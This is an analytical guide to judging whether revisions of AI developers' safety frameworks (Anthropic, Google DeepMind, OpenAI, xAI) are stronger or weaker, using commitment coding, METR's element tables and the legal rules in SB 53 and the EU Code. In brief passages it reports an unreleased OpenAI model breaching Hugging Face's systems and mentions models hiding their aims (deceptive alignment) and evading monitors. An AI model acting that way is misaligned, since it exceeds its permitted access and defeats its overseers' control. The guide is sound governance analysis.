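# How to judge whether a revised AI safety framework is stronger or weaker

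## What safety frameworks promise and what "stronger" can mean

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The usual risks are help with chemical or biological weapons, automated attacks on computer networks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a wider group of companies promised to publish frameworks too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one at the time. Six other companies had made the Seoul promise but not kept it.

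Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but legislators now build on them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own text. Lawyers cannot yet say what counts as a violation, but a developer could change what the state can fine it for by replacing "will" with "may".

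Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework in under three years. A revision can tighten or loosen a company's rules, and the company's own announcement rarely makes clear which. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) called version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework the company's most comprehensive approach yet, but Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks on four of their criteria after reading the same revision.

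### How the parts connect

At the core of a framework is an if-then rule. Here is an invented one:

> If a model breaks into three or more of ten practice company networks without human help, we will not release it until outside testers have tried for 200 hours to make it attack a network and failed. If our safeguards still fail after 60 days, we will stop training more capable models until the safeguards pass.

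The risk is a wave of automated attacks on companies. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which that risk becomes serious, in this case breaking into a defended network unaided. The ten practice networks are the test, which only approximates the threshold, since a model may have the dangerous ability and still fail because the testers gave it poor tools. A careful developer therefore acts on test results well below the danger level. The safeguard is whatever stops the model from attacking on request, such as a filter, and the rule sets how well it has to work. If the safeguard is missing, the developer must first withhold the model and later stop training.

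Stelling and colleagues describe the same structure in risk-management terms. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, and a "key control indicator" is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. Both thresholds depend on the developer's risk tolerance, which is the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a likelihood and a severity. Their example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Without such a figure or scenario, nobody can judge whether a framework should require 200 hours of testing or whether 20 would be enough.

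Real rules have a similar structure but fewer numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying the model. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have such safeguards during development as well. An internal group of safety leaders advises on what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

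Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to catch less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table listing each threshold with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

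### The versions

Four developers' revisions supply the comparisons that follow.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024); 2.0 (February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
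| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (2023); version 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | draft (February 2025); final text (August 2025) |

As of late 2026, the newest known framework versions are Google DeepMind's 3.1 and Anthropic's 3.4. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists version 3.4 first among Anthropic's policies.

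OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds that it mostly drew up in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* to designate a model called Astra as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. The April 2025 text is still the last full framework that OpenAI is known to have published.

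### Four meanings of "stronger"

People who call a revision stronger may mean that the text binds the developer more. They look for firm commitments, which say that the developer will do a specified thing under specified conditions, so that an outsider could tell whether it did. In the invented rule, changing "will not release" to "may delay release" would remove the commitment without changing the threshold, the test or the safeguard.

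They may instead mean that the text demands more safety, through lower thresholds, tougher safeguards or a longer list of risks. This can change independently of how binding the text is. If the developer cut the 200 hours of testing to two, its commitment would be just as binding but almost worthless. Stelling and colleagues concede that their criteria would miss this. A company can score well for defining its thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

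"Stronger" can also mean that outsiders can check more of what the developer does. Published test results, dated goals and reviewers with access to internal evidence all help. A developer can firmly commit to a security measure inside its own data centre and still leave the public unable to tell whether it exists.

The most important sense of "stronger" is that the developer will act more safely, and a framework's text is weak evidence of that. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since reported that it cut its research clusters off from the internet and now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. If this account is accurate,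 OpenAI's practice became stricter while its framework stayed the same, so comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed the change.

The third version of Anthropic's policy is stronger in one of these senses but weaker in another, because its text binds the company less than before. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Most of its plans are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals, Anthropic says, "are not hard commitments".

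Outsiders, however, can check more. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent, and the new policy requires regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The Roadmap goals also carry dates. One goal from February 2026, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Readers can see the goal, the deadline and the reported result, though Anthropic itself compared the method with the bug bounty programme. Analysts will call version 3 weaker if they judge it by whether it forbids Anthropic to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards,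 but they may well call it stronger if they judge it by how much the public will learn about that model.

### Two functions of a framework

Which meaning deserves the most weight depends on what a framework is for, and Stelling and colleagues distinguish two functions.

Internal learning is one of them. Staff write down how the company manages risk now and revise the document as they find out what works. Nobody has much practice preparing for abilities that no model has yet, so some early rules will work badly. For example, Anthropic's first policy called for a round of evaluations every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and argued that the extra time had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense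 of testing thoroughly. If Anthropic was right, the change improved safety even though it loosened a rule.

The other function is external accountability, which lets regulators, investors and the public compare the company's conduct with its stated commitments. For this purpose, the same episode is an argument for precision. Anthropic could report a three-day lapse only because it had committed to testing every three months rather than "regularly".

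A vague sentence can therefore serve a company's staff well but be useless to everyone else. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This is reasonable for a safety team, whose staff can reopen the argument when monitoring gives them a reason to and otherwise spend their time on other work. But it gives outsiders no way to find a violation, because Google DeepMind complies whether or not it ever updates a safety case.

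Stelling and colleagues take no position on which function frameworks should serve, though they find that current ones suit learning better. That neutrality is getting harder to maintain for large developers in California, because SB 53 penalizes them for breaching their frameworks, and the penalties can't apply to a sentence that nobody can breach.

A developer can make firm commitments and still learn from experience if it openly replaces those that prove mistaken and explains why. Anthropic now requires itself to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the changes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that weakened passages in Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks, so readers could not tell whether the companies had learned something or were backing away from a commitment. Even with an open log, a company about to break a rule can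 amend it first, so changes made close to a major release are the hardest to interpret.

### Who does the judging

SaferAI scores only the published text, using a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria with scoring rules for each. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, collects frameworks and describes their common elements without scoring them, and warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria and grades from A to F, and left it to others to apply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades companies as a whole in its AI Safety Index, using 33 indicators that cover much more than frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers wider safety practice.

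Because these assessments cover different subjects, they rank companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to what each assessment counts. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas the broader assessments also give credit for work such as safety research and model cards.

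Individual analysts don't use a fixed scale and usually focus on the clause they think is decisive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic. Calvin objects that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

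## Lining up the old and new versions

Calvin objects to something missing from version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and nobody could discover the gap by reading version 3 alone. Judging a revision therefore starts with the full text of both the new version and the one it replaced, along with any change log the developer published.

The older version can be hard to find. Anthropic keeps its current policy at one web address, so each new version replaces the last one there. METR's index includes the older versions, so it is a good place to start.

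### Matching the passages

An analyst should first split the old version into single duties and give each one a row in a table. The analyst should then put the matching passage from the new version next to each duty, leaving the cell empty if there is none. An empty cell marks a possible deletion. After that, the analyst should read through the new version and add rows for duties that have no counterpart in the old one. People who start from the new version find the additions easily but tend to miss the deletions, because nothing in the new text shows where a sentence was removed.

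Provisions have to be matched by content, because developers rename and rearrange them. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "Critical" for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws of every severity without human help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from 2026, has a similar description under "Tier 3". Software that compares texts word by word would miss this connection. It works better on small revisions, where it can catch a single "will" changed to "may".

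METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, and a side-by-side copy of its August and November drafts illustrates this kind of comparison. The August draft gives examples of risks that the developer should review, including concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression. The November draft deletes the examples from that passage.

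The August summary has a line allowing development or release "only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". The November summary lacks that line, but the November contents list still includes a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The line may only have moved, so the analyst has to read that section before recording it as dropped.

METR also marks whether each passage of the November draft comes from the EU's rules, SB 53, or neither. Analysts could usefully do the same, since a developer has less freedom to delete a passage that a law requires.

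### Announcements and change logs

A company's announcement of a new version is a poor guide to what was deleted. Companies have an obvious reason to advertise additions, and a deletion often has no name to put in a list of changes. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 may well be as comprehensive as Flynn and colleagues claimed and still deserve the lower marks that Stelling and colleagues gave it. When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the document applies "relevant parts" of its existing approach, but it did not list the parts it had left out.

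The omission need not be deliberate. In August 2024, METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a guide to what AI companies' frameworks have in common. It said that language models could give detailed advice on biological weapons but were not a substantial improvement over a search engine. In the November 2024 edition, METR removed the comparison with search engines and reported that OpenAI had rated two new models as a medium risk. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but also an important change in the assessment of the danger. METR's page for the guide notes only that the document was updated and links to the original.

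A change log is better, because it commits the developer to listing the changes. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to record "any differences" from the previous text. But the developer still writes the log and decides how to describe each difference. The analyst should read the log before matching the passages, then check it against the finished table. An empty cell that the log does not mention is itself worth reporting.

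### Nine elements as rows

A table with one row per duty quickly becomes too long to read, so the analyst needs to group the rows under headings. *Common Elements* provides nine, each with excerpts from the companies' frameworks. The table below lists these elements and the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which METR found each one in March 2025.

| Element | What to look for in both versions | Frameworks with it |
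|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model's files from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a released model | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will stop a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop training | 7 |
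| Full capability elicitation | Testing that tries to draw out all the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the developer tests, and how often | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 10 |
| Updating policies | When and how the developer revises the framework | 12 |

For the first edition, METR looked for themes shared by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then quoted passages that touched on each theme. This produced eight elements, with halting development and halting deployment combined in one. The November 2024 edition covers the same companies and elements but takes its Anthropic excerpts from version 2.0 of the company's framework, released the month before.

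The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies. METR added Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and checked whether their frameworks contained the elements it had already identified. It also split the halting element into two and added tables showing which elements each framework contains and which threats it covers.

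METR published the latest known edition on 9 December 2025. It covers the same twelve companies and nine elements but draws on newer texts, including Google DeepMind's version 3.0, OpenAI's version 2 and xAI's final framework. METR now also quotes the matching passages of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice beside the excerpts. The excerpts predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

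METR's March edition quotes version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and its December edition quotes version 3.0, so the two editions can supply part of a comparison. The next table uses them, the Future of Life Institute's notes on version 3.0, and the sentence about safety cases quoted earlier to fill three rows.

| Element | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | CCLs for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its own aims | Adds an exploratory CCL for harmful manipulation | More risks |
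| Deployment mitigations | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Looser wording |
| Updating policies | Google DeepMind "will publish substantive revisions as appropriate" | It will update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has grounds to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it | Gains a deadline |

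The revision is mixed even across these three rows, stronger on some dimensions and weaker on others. Regulation probably influenced the wording of the last row. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, has been "materially undermined", and Google DeepMind uses almost the same phrase.

Excerpts aren't enough to show that something was deleted, though. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed five problems that the company hoped to address in later versions, such as how to handle models whose reasoning an automated monitor can no longer follow. The passage on updates that METR quotes from version 3.0 contains neither such a list nor a promise to publish revisions. Either might appear elsewhere in the document, so an analyst has to search the full text before leaving that cell of the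 comparison table empty.

### What the elements leave out

Because *Common Elements* records only whether a framework addresses a subject, a framework can weaken considerably without losing an element.

For example, OpenAI said in its 2023 framework that it would deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. METR counted this as a condition for halting deployment. In December, METR still counted the element as present, but the passages it then quoted had replaced the fixed limit with a procedure that leaves the decision to OpenAI's leaders, "including accepting any residual risks".

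xAI lost a deadline in the same way. In its draft of February 2025, it planned to release an updated version within three months. The final text came out after six, and in it xAI merely intends "to publish updates". Both texts count as having an update policy.

Totals can also hide changes in which frameworks are counted. Nine frameworks set out the timing of evaluations in March 2025 and nine did so in December, but xAI had dropped off the list and Meta had joined it. Some apparent changes may come from how a framework was read. In December, METR quoted Nvidia's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" as a condition for halting development, although it had not counted Nvidia under that element in March. The Nvidia passages that appear in both editions are identical, so METR may have read an unchanged document differently.

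The excerpts under an element also differ in how firmly they commit the company. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, writes that it "must" pause further development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 appears under both halting elements because of a passage about when a model's risk is acceptable. That passage contains no express promise to stop. It gives examples of conditions that would be sufficient, including a judgement that the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks.

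The choice of rows is also biased. METR began with what three companies had in common, so a subject that all three neglected could not become an element. There is no row for risk tolerance or for competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its duties because of what rivals do. An analyst comparing two versions should add rows for both.

### A grid built from the EU's Code

The Future of Life Institute took the rows of its comparison table from an outside standard, the EU's Code of Practice. The table, which is separate from the institute's grades, compares frameworks with a measure in the code that calls for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with reasons and safety margins. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, version 1.1 of Meta's and xAI's August 2025 text. It also has columns for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba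 Cloud, but the institute found no public framework for any of them.

Comparing frameworks with the Code reveals a gap even when every company shares it. The institute says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains how it arrived at its thresholds. xAI does give numbers. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But the institute finds that xAI doesn't connect these numbers to particular threats or safeguards. METR's table would show that xAI has thresholds, but not that these connections are missing.

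The grid gives each developer one column, which makes it hard to compare versions. For Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute labels one cell as covering both version 2.0 and version 3.0, so a reader can't tell from that cell what changed. An analyst who borrows the layout should give each version its own column. The Code covers only what its drafters thought to ask for, and a company can fill a cell by adopting the Code's vocabulary, so it makes sense to use METR's elements for the main rows and the Code's measures to look for gaps.

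### Which document counts

In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed with the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the new document addresses specific legal duties. Outsiders now have to decide which documents to compare with each other.

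OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. For the EU, the same document is the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI has at least three relevant texts, and a change to the fuller EU text might never appear in the summary.

SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with its framework, so which document counts as OpenAI's framework could affect what California can enforce. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent sentence. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high without further safeguards, and may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. If only the designated document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, counts under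 SB 53, California would have a harder time fining OpenAI for training past the Critical level than for releasing a model OpenAI had judged too risky.

When a company's commitments are spread across separate documents, readers can also easily mistake a duty that has moved for one that has been dropped. METR listed persuasion among the risks in OpenAI's 2023 framework, but the December list for version 2 does not include it. Someone comparing only the two Preparedness Frameworks would conclude that OpenAI had removed it. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation", such as the use of models for influence operations or election interference.

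OpenAI's commitments on persuasion still became weaker. Under the 2023 framework, it graded persuasion from low to critical and tied the grade to limits on deployment. In the 2026 document, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no graded tiers for it, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The topic also returned more than a year after version 2 came out. The table should record that the topic reappeared in another document with weaker duties, and give the date.

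METR similarly warns that a gap between a company's published policy and the law does not prove a breach, partly because the company may keep separate compliance documents. An analyst should therefore search a developer's other documents before concluding that it has dropped a duty, but still compare each document with its own predecessor. An analyst who treated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a revision of the Preparedness Framework would list many deletions that OpenAI never made.

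### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 and the EU's Code both require developers to explain revisions, but to different audiences. The table lists the provisions as METR quotes them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | At least once a year | Every 12 months from placing the model on the market, or sooner if the developer has grounds to doubt the framework or its own adherence |
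| Changes that need explaining | Any "material modification" | Any update |
| What the developer must produce | The modified framework and a justification | A changelog covering how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |

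The Code is stricter about what a developer must explain, but the public may see little of the explanation. It requires companies to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California requires publication whenever a change is material. The provision does not define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether replacing "will" with "may" qualifies. Its 30-day limit also appears to let a company work under a new version for a month before publishing it.

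Neither provision on updates names a penalty. SB 53's fines for breaking one's own framework could still apply, because OpenAI promises in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Missing that deadline would breach both the framework and the statute. In the passage on updates that METR quotes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to a review at least once a year but makes no similar promise about a changelog. OpenAI could therefore remove a duty found only in the Preparedness Framework with less explanation.

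These provisions let developers weaken a framework as long as they explain the change. However, the Code also requires a framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art", so a signatory that dropped a safeguard still common among its competitors might have to defend the decision to the AI Office. SB 53's provision on revisions sets no such minimum.

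## Counting firm commitments

After placing the old and new passages side by side, the analyst has to decide how firmly each one binds the developer. Searching for "will" and "may" is a quick way to start, but it is unreliable because a developer can write "will" and still leave every decision to its own discretion. Asking the same six questions about each sentence is safer.

| Question | Answer that binds | Answer that doesn't |
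|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The company, or a named role or team | Nobody in particular, as in "safeguards will be reviewed" |
| What verb binds them? | "Will", "must" | "May", "aim to" |
| What do they have to do? | Something outsiders could recognise as done | "Consider", "address" |
| What triggers it? | An event or a test result | The developer's own view that action is needed |
| By when? | A date, or a stage such as release | No time given |
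| What lets them out? | Nothing, or a narrow exception that they must disclose | "As appropriate", or the conduct of rivals |

A sentence is a firm commitment if it gives a binding answer to every question. If the verb is binding but something else is missing, such as the deadline, the analyst can code the sentence as partial. If the developer could decline to act without breaking its word, the sentence is discretionary, whatever its verb. The analyst should also record which questions lack a binding answer, since a revision may add one binding answer and remove another.

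In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards", but only if it deems that a deployment warrants such testing and if good outside testing is available. This commitment is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could release every model without outside testing and not break it. Its rule to "halt further development" at the Critical level is much firmer. OpenAI still judges whether a model has reached that level, but it would break the rule if it then kept training without first specifying adequate safeguards.

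### Verbs and qualifiers

"Will" usually marks a promise, but it can also mark a prediction. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google writes that evidence from testing "will enable us to assess residual risk", which commits it to nothing. Developers also make commitments in the present tense. Google writes in the same document that "we conduct a risk assessment" for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google presents this as its protocol, so an analyst can reasonably count it as a firm commitment. It is stronger than the closest passage in version 2.0, where Google DeepMind (2025) wrote "we intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly", but a search for "will" would miss the improvement.

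The meaning of "would" depends on whether the document is a policy in force or a draft. In a policy in force, "if a model crosses the threshold, we would withhold it" means much the same as "we will withhold it". In a draft, "would" describes what the developer will do if it adopts the draft, so the analyst should code the sentence as a proposed commitment.

A company that says it will "aim to", "intend to" or "strive to" do something promises only effort, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it tried. In both versions of its framework, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so it could tell them nothing and still claim to have kept its word. A recommendation is weaker still when the developer addresses it to the whole industry, as Google DeepMind does with its security levels.

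A commitment that uses "may" is discretionary when the developer is giving itself permission, but it can be valuable when it gives someone else power over the developer's managers. For example, OpenAI provides that its board "may reverse a decision".

When a commitment includes "as appropriate", the analyst has to check which part of the sentence the phrase applies to. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a set of safeguards that includes, "as appropriate", measures such as misuse filtering. The phrase leaves the choice of safeguards open, but Google DeepMind still has to develop some. In a sentence like "we will test safeguards as appropriate", it would remove the duty to test.

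### xAI's changes in 2025

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI weakened several commitments between its February 2025 draft and its final text in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In August, according to their quotation, it wrote only that it "may also provide vetted and qualified external red teams" with unredacted versions of its publications. The new wording makes the action optional and also changes what the action is. Even if xAI had written "will", it would have committed only to giving the red teams documents, not to having them test its safeguards.

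xAI made notifying law enforcement optional and dropped the deadline. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI as committing in February to do so "immediately", and as writing "we may notify" in August.

They also describe a shift from "would" to "may", and the frameworks' introductory passages fit that description. In February, xAI (2025) wrote that under the draft "Grok would apply heightened safeguards" to requests that pose a foreseeable risk of large-scale violence. In August, xAI (2025) introduced the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage its models' safety. Because this phrase is in the section on scope, xAI could argue that it qualifies every later promise. A specific "will" later in the framework should probably count for more than a general introduction, but the analyst should note that xAI could make this argument.

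xAI proposed some commitments and then adopted weaker ones, so strictly it didn't withdraw rules that were in force. Stelling and colleagues are right to call this a weakening, but two details of their reading are open to question. They list the change from "qualified" to "vetted and qualified" red teams as discretionary wording, but it could set a higher standard for the testers. Elsewhere in the study, they also describe xAI as committing "more firmly" to expert red teaming than other companies do, which is hard to reconcile with the loss they report.

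xAI had set a deadline of 10 May 2025 for its final framework, so the watchdog group The Midas Project could point out that xAI had missed it (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

The August text still contained promises that xAI could break. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that, according to company documents, xAI violated the policy almost immediately by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1.

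xAI has since replaced the August text twice. In December, xAI (2025) named the red-teaming protocols of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the practices that it "references". In the matching sentence from June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer mentions them. "References" never obliged xAI to follow the protocols, so this edit costs some specificity but no firm commitment.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

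Google DeepMind's change from "will be updated" to "may be updated" for its safety cases is harder to code than it looks. Stelling and colleagues quote both sentences accurately, but the coding also depends on the sentence that follows each one.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also said that the model's safeguards "may be updated as well". In version 3.0, Google uses "may" for both safety cases and safeguards, then adds that material updates to a safety case "will be submitted" to the appropriate governance function. Each passage contains one "will" and one "may", so counting the words would show no change. But "will" now applies only to the review that follows if Google decides to make an update, whereas in version 2.0 it applied to the update itself.

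The old sentence wasn't fully firm either. Its passive verb leaves out who updates the safety case, and it sets no date, so Google DeepMind could have waited years without clearly breaking it. Neither version's disclosure section includes a promise to publish safety cases. By the six questions, the revision changed a partial commitment into a discretionary one.

Other passages partly offset this weakening. Under both versions, Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Version 2.0 applied this rule to general availability, while version 3.0 applies it to all external deployments and, for models that could speed up AI research, to large-scale internal use. Google also says in version 3.0 that it conducts a further risk assessment when a later version of a model is materially more capable.

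Version 3.0 still has a gap when circumstances change but the model does not. If attackers found a new way past the safeguards a month after release, the framework would leave Google to decide whether to reopen the safety case.

Stelling and colleagues say they score discretionary wording lower than firm commitments. Yet they gave Google DeepMind's "may be updated" sentence 75% on monitoring whether safeguards still work, the highest mark of any company, because Google DeepMind was the most explicit about such monitoring. An analyst who counts only firm commitments would give that sentence no credit. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things, so their results shouldn't be combined in one tally.

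### Competitor clauses

Some escape clauses appear far from the commitments they weaken. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk.

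OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that last claim.

One clause lets OpenAI loosen several commitments in response to a rival's conduct. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, it could weaken the requirements for security controls, for safeguards against misuse before external release, and for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In the comparison table, the analyst should therefore list the clause as an exception beside every commitment it affects, because a separate row would make it look like an additional commitment.

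The conditions leave OpenAI fairly little room to adjust its commitments formally, but they don't apply when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. In making that judgment, the group also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments". It could therefore take a rival's weak safeguards into account and find OpenAI's own sufficient, without a formal adjustment to announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the comparison.

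Stelling and colleagues also find a competitor clause in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. They quote the phrase "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", with a page number, but it does not appear in the framework. Their reading is still largely right. On that page, Google lists the considerations that bear on whether a model's risk is acceptable, including the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". For deployment safeguards, the comparison covers only the misuse CCLs. For security, it also covers AI research, and Google may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

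Stelling and colleagues also say that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is correct for deployment safeguards but not for security. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the comparison is instead with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", even if those models have demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Stelling and colleagues do not list this further weakening, and Google DeepMind attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to it.

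Google's reason is that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. This argument has some merit, because if anyone can download an equally capable model with no filter, a filter on Google's model will stop few determined attackers. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards.

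The main objection is that each company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others, so standards could fall across the industry. Suppose that developer A's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, B's stop 95% and C's stop 80%. A could drop to 85% and remain more protective than C, and B could then do the same, citing A and C. While C's model is available, the added risk may be small. But if a regulator later forces C to withdraw its model, the two remaining models will be easier to misuse than they were before C's release. OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline, though OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased.

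Competitor clauses are common enough that an analyst should search every framework for them. Anthropic's version 2.2 had one, and Meta includes a comparison with rivals in its threshold, which applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A rival's earlier release could therefore keep Meta's duties from ever taking effect.

### Affordance analysis

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) offers a different way to code a framework, drawing on affordance theory. The theory studies what an object makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. For example, only someone with the key can open a locked door.

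Their scheme has six codes: a document can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them. The scheme also includes conditions, such as whether the person can perceive the option and has the institutional standing to use it. Coggins and colleagues apply it to three actors in OpenAI's framework: the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

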